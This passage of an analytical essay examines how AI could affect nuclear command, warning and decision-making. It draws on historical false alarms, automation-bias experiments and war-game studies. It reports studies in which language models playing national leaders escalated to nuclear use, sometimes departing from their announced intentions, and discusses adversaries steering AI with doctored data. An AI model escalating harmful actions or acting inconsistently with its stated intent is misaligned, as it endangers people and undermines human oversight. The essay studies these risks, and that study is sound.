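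Parke (2023), a disarmament campaigner, adds that people who cannot follow how a machine reaches its decisions will struggle to tell whether it is malfunctioning or whether somebody has tampered with it. Schwartz and Horowitz see the same risk in using machine learning for a launch system instead of fixed rules like the Dead Hand's. Current AI models may also produce outputs that depart from their users' goals, according to an article in War on the Rocks, whereas a fixed rule, even a bad one, is the one that somebody wrote down.

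Training data are another weak point. The strategist P. W. Singer observes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that there are no data on fighting a nuclear war. Militaries have watched missile tests and space launches for decades, so a model could learn what a rocket plume looks like. But nobody has recorded what happens to sensors and telephone lines in the first minutes of a nuclear attack on a capital, which is the situation an automatic launch system would be built to recognise.

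An enemy might also manipulate the inputs. Singer argues that a trusted system would have to be adversarially robust, meaning that opponents could not steer it with doctored data, and that engineers have found this very hard to achieve. In the Pugwash conference talk *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) called for research on, among other topics, an adversary's use of AI to compromise command networks or expose leaders to disinformation. Fixed rules are vulnerable too, since an enemy who learned the conditions could fake or avoid them, but a trained model can also have weak spots that its own builders have never found. McGuire is less worried because AI can also help detect fakes, and Vaddi thinks scholars may have dwelt on the problem too much given how little AI is used in nuclear decision support.

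Lin's main historical example is better evidence against automation than against AI. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces exactly what the sensors would show during one. But a fixed rule would have made the same mistake, since catching it took someone who could look beyond the sensor data.

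Lin also gives a checklist for judging which uses of AI are less risky:

- mistakes would cost little
- companies already do something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against a clear truth
- the rest of the system can work without it
- somebody can limit the damage if it fails

An AI that ordered launches would fail nearly all of these tests, but so would a box of relays that ordered launches.

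Machine learning would therefore probably make an automatic launch system more dangerous, but most of the danger would exist without it. The added danger is uncertain because AI could help to resolve conflicting signals faster, as Lin allows, and a trained model might recognise a false alarm that a crude rule would miss.

### When the machine looks good enough

AI could also affect whether anyone builds an automatic launch system. A general today has much better computers than the Soviet planners who turned down full automation, and may trust them more. Schwartz and Horowitz write that, given the last few years of progress in AI, a state's claim to have automated nuclear launch could easily seem technically credible to an adversary. The same progress could persuade the state's own planners that automation would work.

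ChinaTalk's host said he would choose a self-driving taxi over an average human driver "10 times out of 10". He expects that within five or ten years AI will also be better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" at gathering intelligence and picking targets. Vaddi replied that this was probably right, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons would still be political.

The comparison is also weak because a taxi company can count its crashes over millions of journeys, whereas an automatic launch system would produce almost no record to judge it by. Even forty years without a false launch would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false-launch rate as high as about 7% a year. Engineers could run millions of simulated crises, but these would test the system only against situations the engineers had thought of. A state could come to trust such a machine because AI had done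 well elsewhere, without good evidence that it could do this job.

If this happened, AI would have moved a state from the left column of the table to the right. That is a serious objection to the claim that AI doesn't matter, but a much weaker one to the original argument, because the thing to look for would still be a machine that decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

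AI can also raise the risk of nuclear war even when it has no role in command and control. Lin gives the example of missile submarines, the mainstay of a secure second strike. An adversary that used AI and advanced sensors to locate them might be tempted to try a disarming first strike. The threatened state would then have a reason to launch sooner, or to set up a launch that needs no human decision.

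McGuire and Vaddi disagree about how soon AI could make submarines easy to find. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and doubts that vessels hundreds of feet long can stay hidden, because AI is good at picking signals out of noise and will need less signal to detect them. He would not count on concealment even for the next five to ten years, though he would still build the Columbia class, the next American missile submarines. Vaddi doesn't think submarines will become easy to find soon, and he expects navies to use AI to avoid detection too. But he said that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

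Neither man offered measurements. Lin pointed out that AI cannot get around the laws of physics, and software can find a faint signal only if some signal reaches a sensor. Whether enough reaches one depends on the sea and the sensors as much as on AI, and the navies that know the most about this are unlikely to publish the answer.

States also hide missiles on trucks. Vaddi described how the United States might try to destroy a launcher somewhere in a forest. If its intelligence were slightly out of date, it might need two or three nuclear weapons. A conventional weapon already circling nearby might destroy the launcher instead, and the United States could then keep fewer nuclear weapons. But the launcher's owner would see its deterrent as vulnerable in a conventional war, and might send its launchers into hiding earlier or plan to fire them sooner.

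Two other routes start with conventional war. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the side that lost them could take the attack as the start of a much worse one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that AI could speed up conventional war so much that a state would fear rapid defeat and automate its nuclear forces in case the enemy attacked its leaders.

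Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning and surveillance could also give leaders more time to decide, which would greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a similar case for decision support, where software might help a president who has only minutes to work out the consequences of sparing some targets and adding others.

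The two-by-two table does not cover any of this. It is a good guide to whether an automatic launch system exists, but a state could let only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still face a higher risk of nuclear war because of a rival's AI. Some of the remedies have nothing to do with AI. Lin points out that a state without silo-based missiles would have less need to launch on warning, and so less to fear from a false warning.

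### Singer's case that no leader would delegate

Singer expects that no government will ever hand the launch decision to a machine, so he thinks both sides of this argument are worrying about something that won't happen. Some of his reasons are technical and legal: the lack of training data, the difficulty of making AI robust against deception, an American law that calls for a human in the loop, and the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi. He concedes that technology can improve and that governments can change or ignore laws, but his main reason is political, and he does not expect it to change.

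Singer argues that leaders are confident in their own judgment. They would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they would be even less likely to let one decide whether to start a nuclear war. In a democracy, just proposing this would end careers. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and China's command rules reserve nuclear launch for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide.

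Singer also thinks that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear war. They want it for fast conventional campaigns, such as the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Those campaigns require repeatedly picking out targets from surroundings that keep changing, whereas nuclear planners mostly aim at large targets that they chose in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is weak evidence, though, since a military would probably not advertise such a project.

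Singer thinks the real danger is that AI will make *people* more likely to start a nuclear war, and he describes three ways this could happen.

The first is an arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Singer thinks no leader would accept being that far behind in AI, because leaders believe that whoever wins the race will win everything, perhaps permanently. Each side therefore sees every advance by the other as a catastrophe.

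The second is miscalculation. AI-generated fakes have already fooled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Military AI also makes mistakes, partly because wars differ and data from the last one are a poor guide to the next. Leaders can't count a rival's AI capabilities the way they count its missiles, and rival military AIs may first interact in a live crisis. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) makes the related argument that having a human in the loop doesn't remove the pitfalls of AI-enabled weapons.

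The third is speed. Singer worries about hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. He estimates that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. People under such time pressure tend to fix on the first idea suggested, and he notes that some of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days and were later dropped. His estimate of the decision time may be too pessimistic for countries with warning satellites. A rocket lifts the glider, so infrared satellites should still detect the launch. Radar confirmation would come later, however, leaving a president relying on one kind of sensor for longer. Singer would rather see governments regulate these weapons than negotiate over AI launching missiles.

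He explains persuasively how AI could mislead or hurry people, but his claim that no leader would delegate the decision is harder to accept. He does not discuss Perimeter, the most obvious counterexample, in the article. Soviet leaders arranged for someone else to make the decision, possibly a junior officer whose name they would never know.

They could do this because Perimeter did not require them to give up power while they were alive. Singer's argument from the vanity of leaders works well in peacetime, when letting a machine decide would mean losing control of the most important choice a leader will ever make. It works badly for a leader who expects to be dead in ten minutes, because he has no such control to lose and might see an automatic system as a way to have his wishes carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz name fear of a decapitation strike as the first reason a state might automate,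 although they agree with Singer that most leaders are unlikely to do it. McGuire adds that Russia is less confident than the United States that its officers would carry out an order.

War games also provide some experimental evidence. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, in which players face an attack that may cut them off from their own forces. Some players delegated launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. Schneider deliberately makes the game short and stressful, and the players were not risking anything real, but they still asked for what Singer says no leader would consider.

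The Soviet record also gives Singer some support, since the high command apparently rejected full automation even when it feared a first strike. It delegated the decision to an unknown officer instead. This is the only well-documented case, however, and the planners were judging the computers of the 1980s.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear weapons comes from an experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play a two-player game as leaders of fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

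Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The options had scores from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, while the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns in the other twelve.

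Payne reports how often each model reached certain levels, as a share of the games it played:

| Model | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the "tactical use" level in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a lower choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

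Singer overstates the 95% figure by saying the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". It is the share of games, some of them dozens of turns long, in which either side reached that level at least once. The level also includes two higher options that only threaten or prepare a strategic strike, so 95% is an upper limit on the share of games in which somebody used a nuclear weapon. The true figure may not be much lower, since Payne mentions only three cases in which a state made such threats without the nuclear threshold having been crossed. Singer also endorses a newspaper headline that said AI was more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but Payne's tournament had no human players. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and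 China, but that game had no nuclear options.

The rules of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. One briefing told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". This was the scenario in which Gemini chose full nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they now have.

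Other set-ups give very different numbers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

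Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the other extreme, a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. Several models launched nearly every time. But in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave a rate of 37%.

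The experiments are good evidence that a language model's restraint can depend on a deadline, the country it is advising or the language it reasons in. A military that tested a model under one set of conditions could not assume that the model would behave the same way in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues also gave a model each crisis prompt five times and found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. Part of this inconsistency comes from their method, since they shuffled the options and used a setting that allows random variation. Even so, a fixed rule doesn't have this problem, because a relay produces the same output every time, even if that output is wrong.

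The experiments cannot show how likely a real command system is to launch, or whether a president would follow a model's advice. No state is known to have connected a language model to such a system, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions. The experiments are most relevant to the bottom row of the table, especially to AI that advises a person.

### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

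Some of these disputes would disappear if people defined their terms. People who say "no AI in NC3" but mean only that AI must not order a launch agree with McGuire, who objects only to the slogan. Similarly, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI integration as already under way, while Singer writes that militaries are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions. Both can be right, because software that protects a nuclear network from hackers is part of a nuclear system but does not make nuclear decisions.

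The phrase "human in the loop" is also ambiguous. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that it has historically covered people who check warning information and fix technical problems, as well as those who make launch decisions. In that sense, a state that fully automated its warning system would have taken humans out of the loop even if the president still gave every order. "Delegating the decision" is ambiguous too. Singer pictures a living leader who defers to a machine, whereas Perimeter's designers were planning for a situation in which the leader was dead.

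The remaining questions depend on evidence rather than definitions. The evidence on whether a frightened leader would choose full automation consists of one Soviet decision and some war games. Whether AI will expose submarines depends on sensors and ocean conditions, and whether it will give leaders more or less time to decide depends on which systems states build first. Nobody outside government knows how much AI is already in nuclear command networks. Lin writes that there is no public information on how any particular country uses it there.

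McGuire and Shanahan, by contrast, could agree on every fact and definition and still disagree about whether a human must make only the first decision to use nuclear weapons or every later one as well. Only the stricter requirement would rule out an automatic system for retaliation.

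## Can a machine decide in effect while a human gives the order?

McGuire and Shanahan agree that a person should make at least the first decision to use nuclear weapons. But nearly everything that person knows about an incoming attack comes through machines. If the person accepts whatever the machines report, a software fault could start a nuclear war even though a human gave the order.

We can roughly measure how much control a person has by how often they would notice that the machine was wrong. An officer who catches most false warnings is a real safeguard, but a promise to keep a human in the loop could also be met by an officer who passes them all on and only adds a delay.

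### Losing control while keeping authority

Software can take over much of a decision by choosing what the leader sees. Satellites, radars and intelligence agencies produce far more data than anyone can read in ten minutes, so people or software must filter it, and leaders can't consider reports they never receive. Shanahan points out that the filtering may happen outside the nuclear network, in conventional sensors or intelligence tools. Leaders may then not know that AI has shaped their picture of the crisis.

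Software can also frame the options. The president's book of preplanned strikes already does this on paper, but planners write it in advance and have time to argue about it. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a faster method that uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A list that software compiles in seconds might leave out the option of waiting, or rank it last, and a commander in a hurry might not notice.

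Lack of time makes both problems worse. A president with seven minutes cannot retrace an analysis that drew on thousands of sensor readings. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

An organisation can also tell its staff to defer to the machine. Keating cites reporting by the magazine +972 that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They read the army's use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the people approving targets were following their commanders' rule, and training them to be more sceptical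 would not have changed much.

None of this requires AI, since officers have always filtered reports and written options for presidents. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who ran the war games described earlier, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from, but that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of what lies behind it. A president can also ask a human briefer where a claim came from, and then ask a second briefer, who may well make different mistakes. A second copy of the same AI model will tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes.

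### AI in warning and decision support as of late 2026

In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But the same article quotes General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, who had told senators in March that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The two statements are compatible if Cotton meant only the planning and staff work around the nuclear network, but he may have meant more.

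The American projects closest to nuclear warning concern missile tracking. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon also wants AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), this project, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, would merge radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture. It would issue alerts with a confidence rating within five seconds of new data arriving, and other command systems could read these alerts directly. In September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for developers.

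Both projects are publicly about tracking and defence, so we can only infer that either tool would affect a nuclear decision. The inference is reasonable because the United States uses many of the same satellites and radars to guide its missile defences and to warn the president. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes a more direct link, an internal Pentagon memo which hinted that the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas that included nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. That could mean anything from a warning tool to a chatbot that summarises maintenance manuals.

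Decision support for conventional war is much further along. Kahn and colleagues write that an American army corps using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, which used to take hours or days. Another inference is that AI may influence a nuclear decision through systems like this before AI enters the nuclear network, because a nuclear crisis would probably grow out of a conventional war.

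Much less is public about China and Russia. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that China is pursuing military AI similar to America's, while Chinese experts warn that it could weaken deterrence or lead to nuclear use. These findings don't show what China has installed. In a discussion of conventional combat, Kahn and colleagues list Russia, China and the United States among the powers experimenting with AI decision support to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It is not publicly known whether Russia uses AI to assess nuclear warnings. Karakaev said in 2024 that replacing the human was impractical, but software could still write the assessment that the human reads.

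### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

People have caught false reports of a nuclear attack before, and how they did it matters for deciding what to automate.

On 9 November 1979, the training tape mentioned earlier caused displays at several American command centres to show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Within minutes, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no attack. They could catch the mistake because they could contact those sites without going through the warning computer.

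On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, screens at different command posts showed different numbers, and the sensors showed nothing. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning computer constantly sent test messages that looked like attack reports with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. The false alarm happened again three days later. The inconsistencies between screens helped to reveal the fault, and software that combined the readings into a single estimate might have hidden it.

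Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated these alarms, counted 147 conference calls between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats. They counted another four at the next level, the threat assessment conference. Computer faults and the misplaced training tape caused three of those four, and a real Soviet missile exercise caused the other.

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely report the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, had to judge the report before ground radars could have detected any missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have begun with far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, but said he had been far from certain.

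Petrov relied on knowledge that the warning system did not have. More generally, Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military context that AI may lack. But Petrov's reasoning could have failed too, since an enemy trying to kill the Soviet leadership might have started with just a few missiles. We also can't judge how reliable people are from three false alarms that they caught, because if they had missed one, there might be nobody left to study the record.

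### How much should an alarm persuade anyone?

Petrov's doubts also made sense mathematically, because nuclear attacks are so much rarer than technical faults. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

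(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

That is about 1%, even though the system detects 99% of attacks, because false alarms far outnumber attacks. Over ten million days, or about 27,000 years, there would be ten attacks and about 1,000 false alarms.

A second sensor that also detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time would confirm nearly all the real attacks but only about ten of the 1,000 false alarms, if its errors were unrelated to the first sensor's.

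| Evidence | Real attacks in ten million days | False alarms in ten million days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 1,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 9.8 | 10 | About 50% |
| The second sensor only repeats the first | 9.9 | 1,000 | About 1% |
| One in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also affects the second | 9.8 | 109 | About 8% |

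Real sensors are probably more like the bottom row than the two above it. Even a small overlap in the causes of their errors removes most of the benefit of adding a second sensor.

An AI system that combines data from all the sensors into one assessment can create this kind of overlap. If one model interprets both the satellite images and the radar tracks, a flaw in the model or a hacker who gets into it can corrupt both interpretations. An officer who sees "attack, high confidence" cannot tell whether the satellites and radar independently detected an attack or the system counted one mistake twice. If three officers each pass the same output to the president, it might also sound like three confirmations.

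Sensor fusion is still useful. The 50% figure comes from combining two sensors, and a well-built program would do the arithmetic better than a tired officer. But the program should display each sensor's report separately, and officers should be able to contact the sensor sites without going through the program, as they did in 1979.

The chance that an alarm is real depends as much on how likely an attack was beforehand as on the sensors. In a severe crisis, the daily probability of an attack might be one in 10,000. The first alarm would then have a 50% chance of being real, and confirmation by an independent sensor would raise that to 99%. Satellites and radar can't measure the starting probability, because it depends on a judgement about the enemy's intentions. Programmers who build a value for it into the software make part of the president's decision in advance.

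The false-alarm rate in the example is also lower than the actual rate in 1979 and 1980, when there was on average one serious technical false alarm every six months. At that rate, with the chance of attack still at one in a million per day, only about one alarm in 5,500 would be real.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct test of it in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively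 tested or still in testing. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all university-educated and no older than 25.

On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Looking only at trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

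The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians' rate barely changed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. People who defer too much to a machine may therefore defer too much to advice in general.

Skill may explain part of the gap between the groups. The civilians identified only 52% of the practice pictures correctly, close to chance, compared with 77% for the cadets, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The participants were also students identifying aeroplanes, not officers assessing a missile attack, and the experiment did not test whether people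 notice a threat when the machine gives no warning.

People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are best read as upper limits, because they probably include many people whose first answer was already correct. If the AI was right in about half the trials, people would have failed to follow it in roughly nine-tenths of those. Still, rejecting correct advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

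A student's thesis tested the nuclear case more directly, in a survey experiment modelled on Petrov's situation. The 113 participants, most of whom had no relevant expertise, worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw a risk assessment they believed came from an AI trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the risk assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

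Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. These percentages represent only 11, 3 and 4 people, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human, and the West Point results suggest that people might have followed a human too.

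The effect of a single earlier mistake fits research that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for nuclear warning, because engineers try to make failures as rare as possible, and an officer might work with such a system for years without seeing it fail.

Using a second AI to check the first may not help much either. The thesis also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several years old, on the same crises. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched in any of its ten runs without the AI assessment. With an assessment from an AI that had been reliable until then, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

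Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was mistaken. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent case shows how a chatbot's mistake can spread through a military. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that intelligence circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, as summarised by Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the intelligence and called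 off the operation.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. A commander would have had little reason to suspect that the central claim came from a chatbot. Schuler adds that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

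CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. One of them said the intelligence report "almost started a war," a claim repeated in the headline of Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported no immediate comment from Central Command, which runs American forces in the region. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Boarding it could have led to fighting with China, but none of these accounts mentions nuclear forces on either side.

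Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be premature, because it isn't clear whether the analyst missed the mistake when checking the chatbot's answer or didn't check it at all. It is clearer that the operation stopped because officials had enough time to go back to the underlying intelligence. A president who has to decide within minutes might not have time to do that.

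### Could AI give leaders more time?

AI could also make false alarms rarer. Agahi suggests it could look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Software that checked for odd data might have caught the faulty chip in 1980 almost at once. In the illustrative example, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 1% to 9%, which is still far too low to justify a launch.

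The argument that AI would give leaders more time is weaker, because faster analysis would not make radar confirmation arrive any sooner. On Blair's timetable, nine minutes pass before the head of Strategic Command starts to brief the president. If software cut this to four, the president would have twelve minutes instead of seven to think and consult advisers. But the extra minutes would come before ground radars had detected anything, when the only evidence came from satellites.

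Militaries may also use the time they save for something else. In the war with Iran, American forces seem to have used faster targeting mainly to strike more targets. One of about a thousand targets on the first day was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people rather than AI, and Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

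For AI to give decision-makers more time in a nuclear crisis, governments would have to reserve the minutes it saves for them. They could, for example, forbid anyone to recommend a launch until the radar data has arrived. Officers would need access to the raw sensor data and training in which the software sometimes fails badly. They would also need to know how well the software had performed in tests, the kind of information the cadets used. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such disclosure would have helped with the report on the Chinese ship. A government could check all of these measures in a fail-safe review of its own forces.

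Designers could also allow the software to lower confidence in an alarm but never to raise it. Its errors could then not create a false warning, though it might dismiss a real attack. A state with submarines hidden at sea could accept that risk, because it could still retaliate after the first warheads exploded. A state that expected to lose its leaders and communications in those explosions would find the risk much harder to accept.

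## Why would a state build such a system, and why would it hide it?

A state that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war has a reason to prepare a launch that doesn't depend on them. It may also want to make a threat it cannot take back, or to make its leaders feel safe enough to wait before firing. The threat works only if adversaries know about the system, but the system can reassure the state's own leaders even if it is kept secret.

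### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Writers on Perimeter most often mention fear of decapitation as the motive. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Lowther and McGiffin write that the Soviet Union apparently wanted to deter the United States from targeting its leaders, and to let those leaders ride out a first strike without losing the ability to strike back. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such a system might appeal most to leaders without a secure second strike.

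A machine that waits for nuclear explosions can launch only the weapons that survive them. It is therefore most useful to a state whose missiles would outlast its chain of command, for example because they are on trucks or in very hard silos. If the missiles themselves would be destroyed, the machine would have to fire on warning, and a false alarm from the warning sensors could trigger it.

Leaders can also prepare for their own deaths by authorizing other people to launch, as American presidents did with some generals and admirals. But this works only if they trust those people. An officer might refuse to fire, and even Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, could not say whether he would have pushed the button. An officer might also fire without good reason. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Vipin Narang's warning that, after delegation, "rogue military officers could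 take matters into their own hands".

Precautions against officers refusing a launch order tend to increase the risk that they will launch without one, and vice versa, which is the conflict between "always" and "never" again. A machine appeals to a leader who distrusts the officers because it won't hesitate or mutiny, though it can malfunction. Perimeter was a compromise that bypassed most of the chain of command but apparently still relied on the officers in the bunker.

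Most people who write about Petrov see an officer whose doubts may have prevented a war, but a leader who worried mainly about a paralysed chain of command might think he could just as easily have dismissed a real attack as a false alarm.

### A threat that nobody can take back

Retaliation cannot undo a nuclear attack. A surviving leader might decide that killing millions more people would achieve nothing, and an attacker who expected this would have less to fear. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how someone can make a threat believable despite having no incentive to carry it out "either before the event or after". He can bind himself to it in advance, and he may gain by doing so because if the threat works he never has to carry it out.

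Schelling argues that a threat is most credible when it leaves hardly any room for discretion. If there is room, the other side will realise that both parties will want an excuse to avoid the disaster when the moment comes. He compares the side making the threat to a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. Another driver who sees this in time has to give way.

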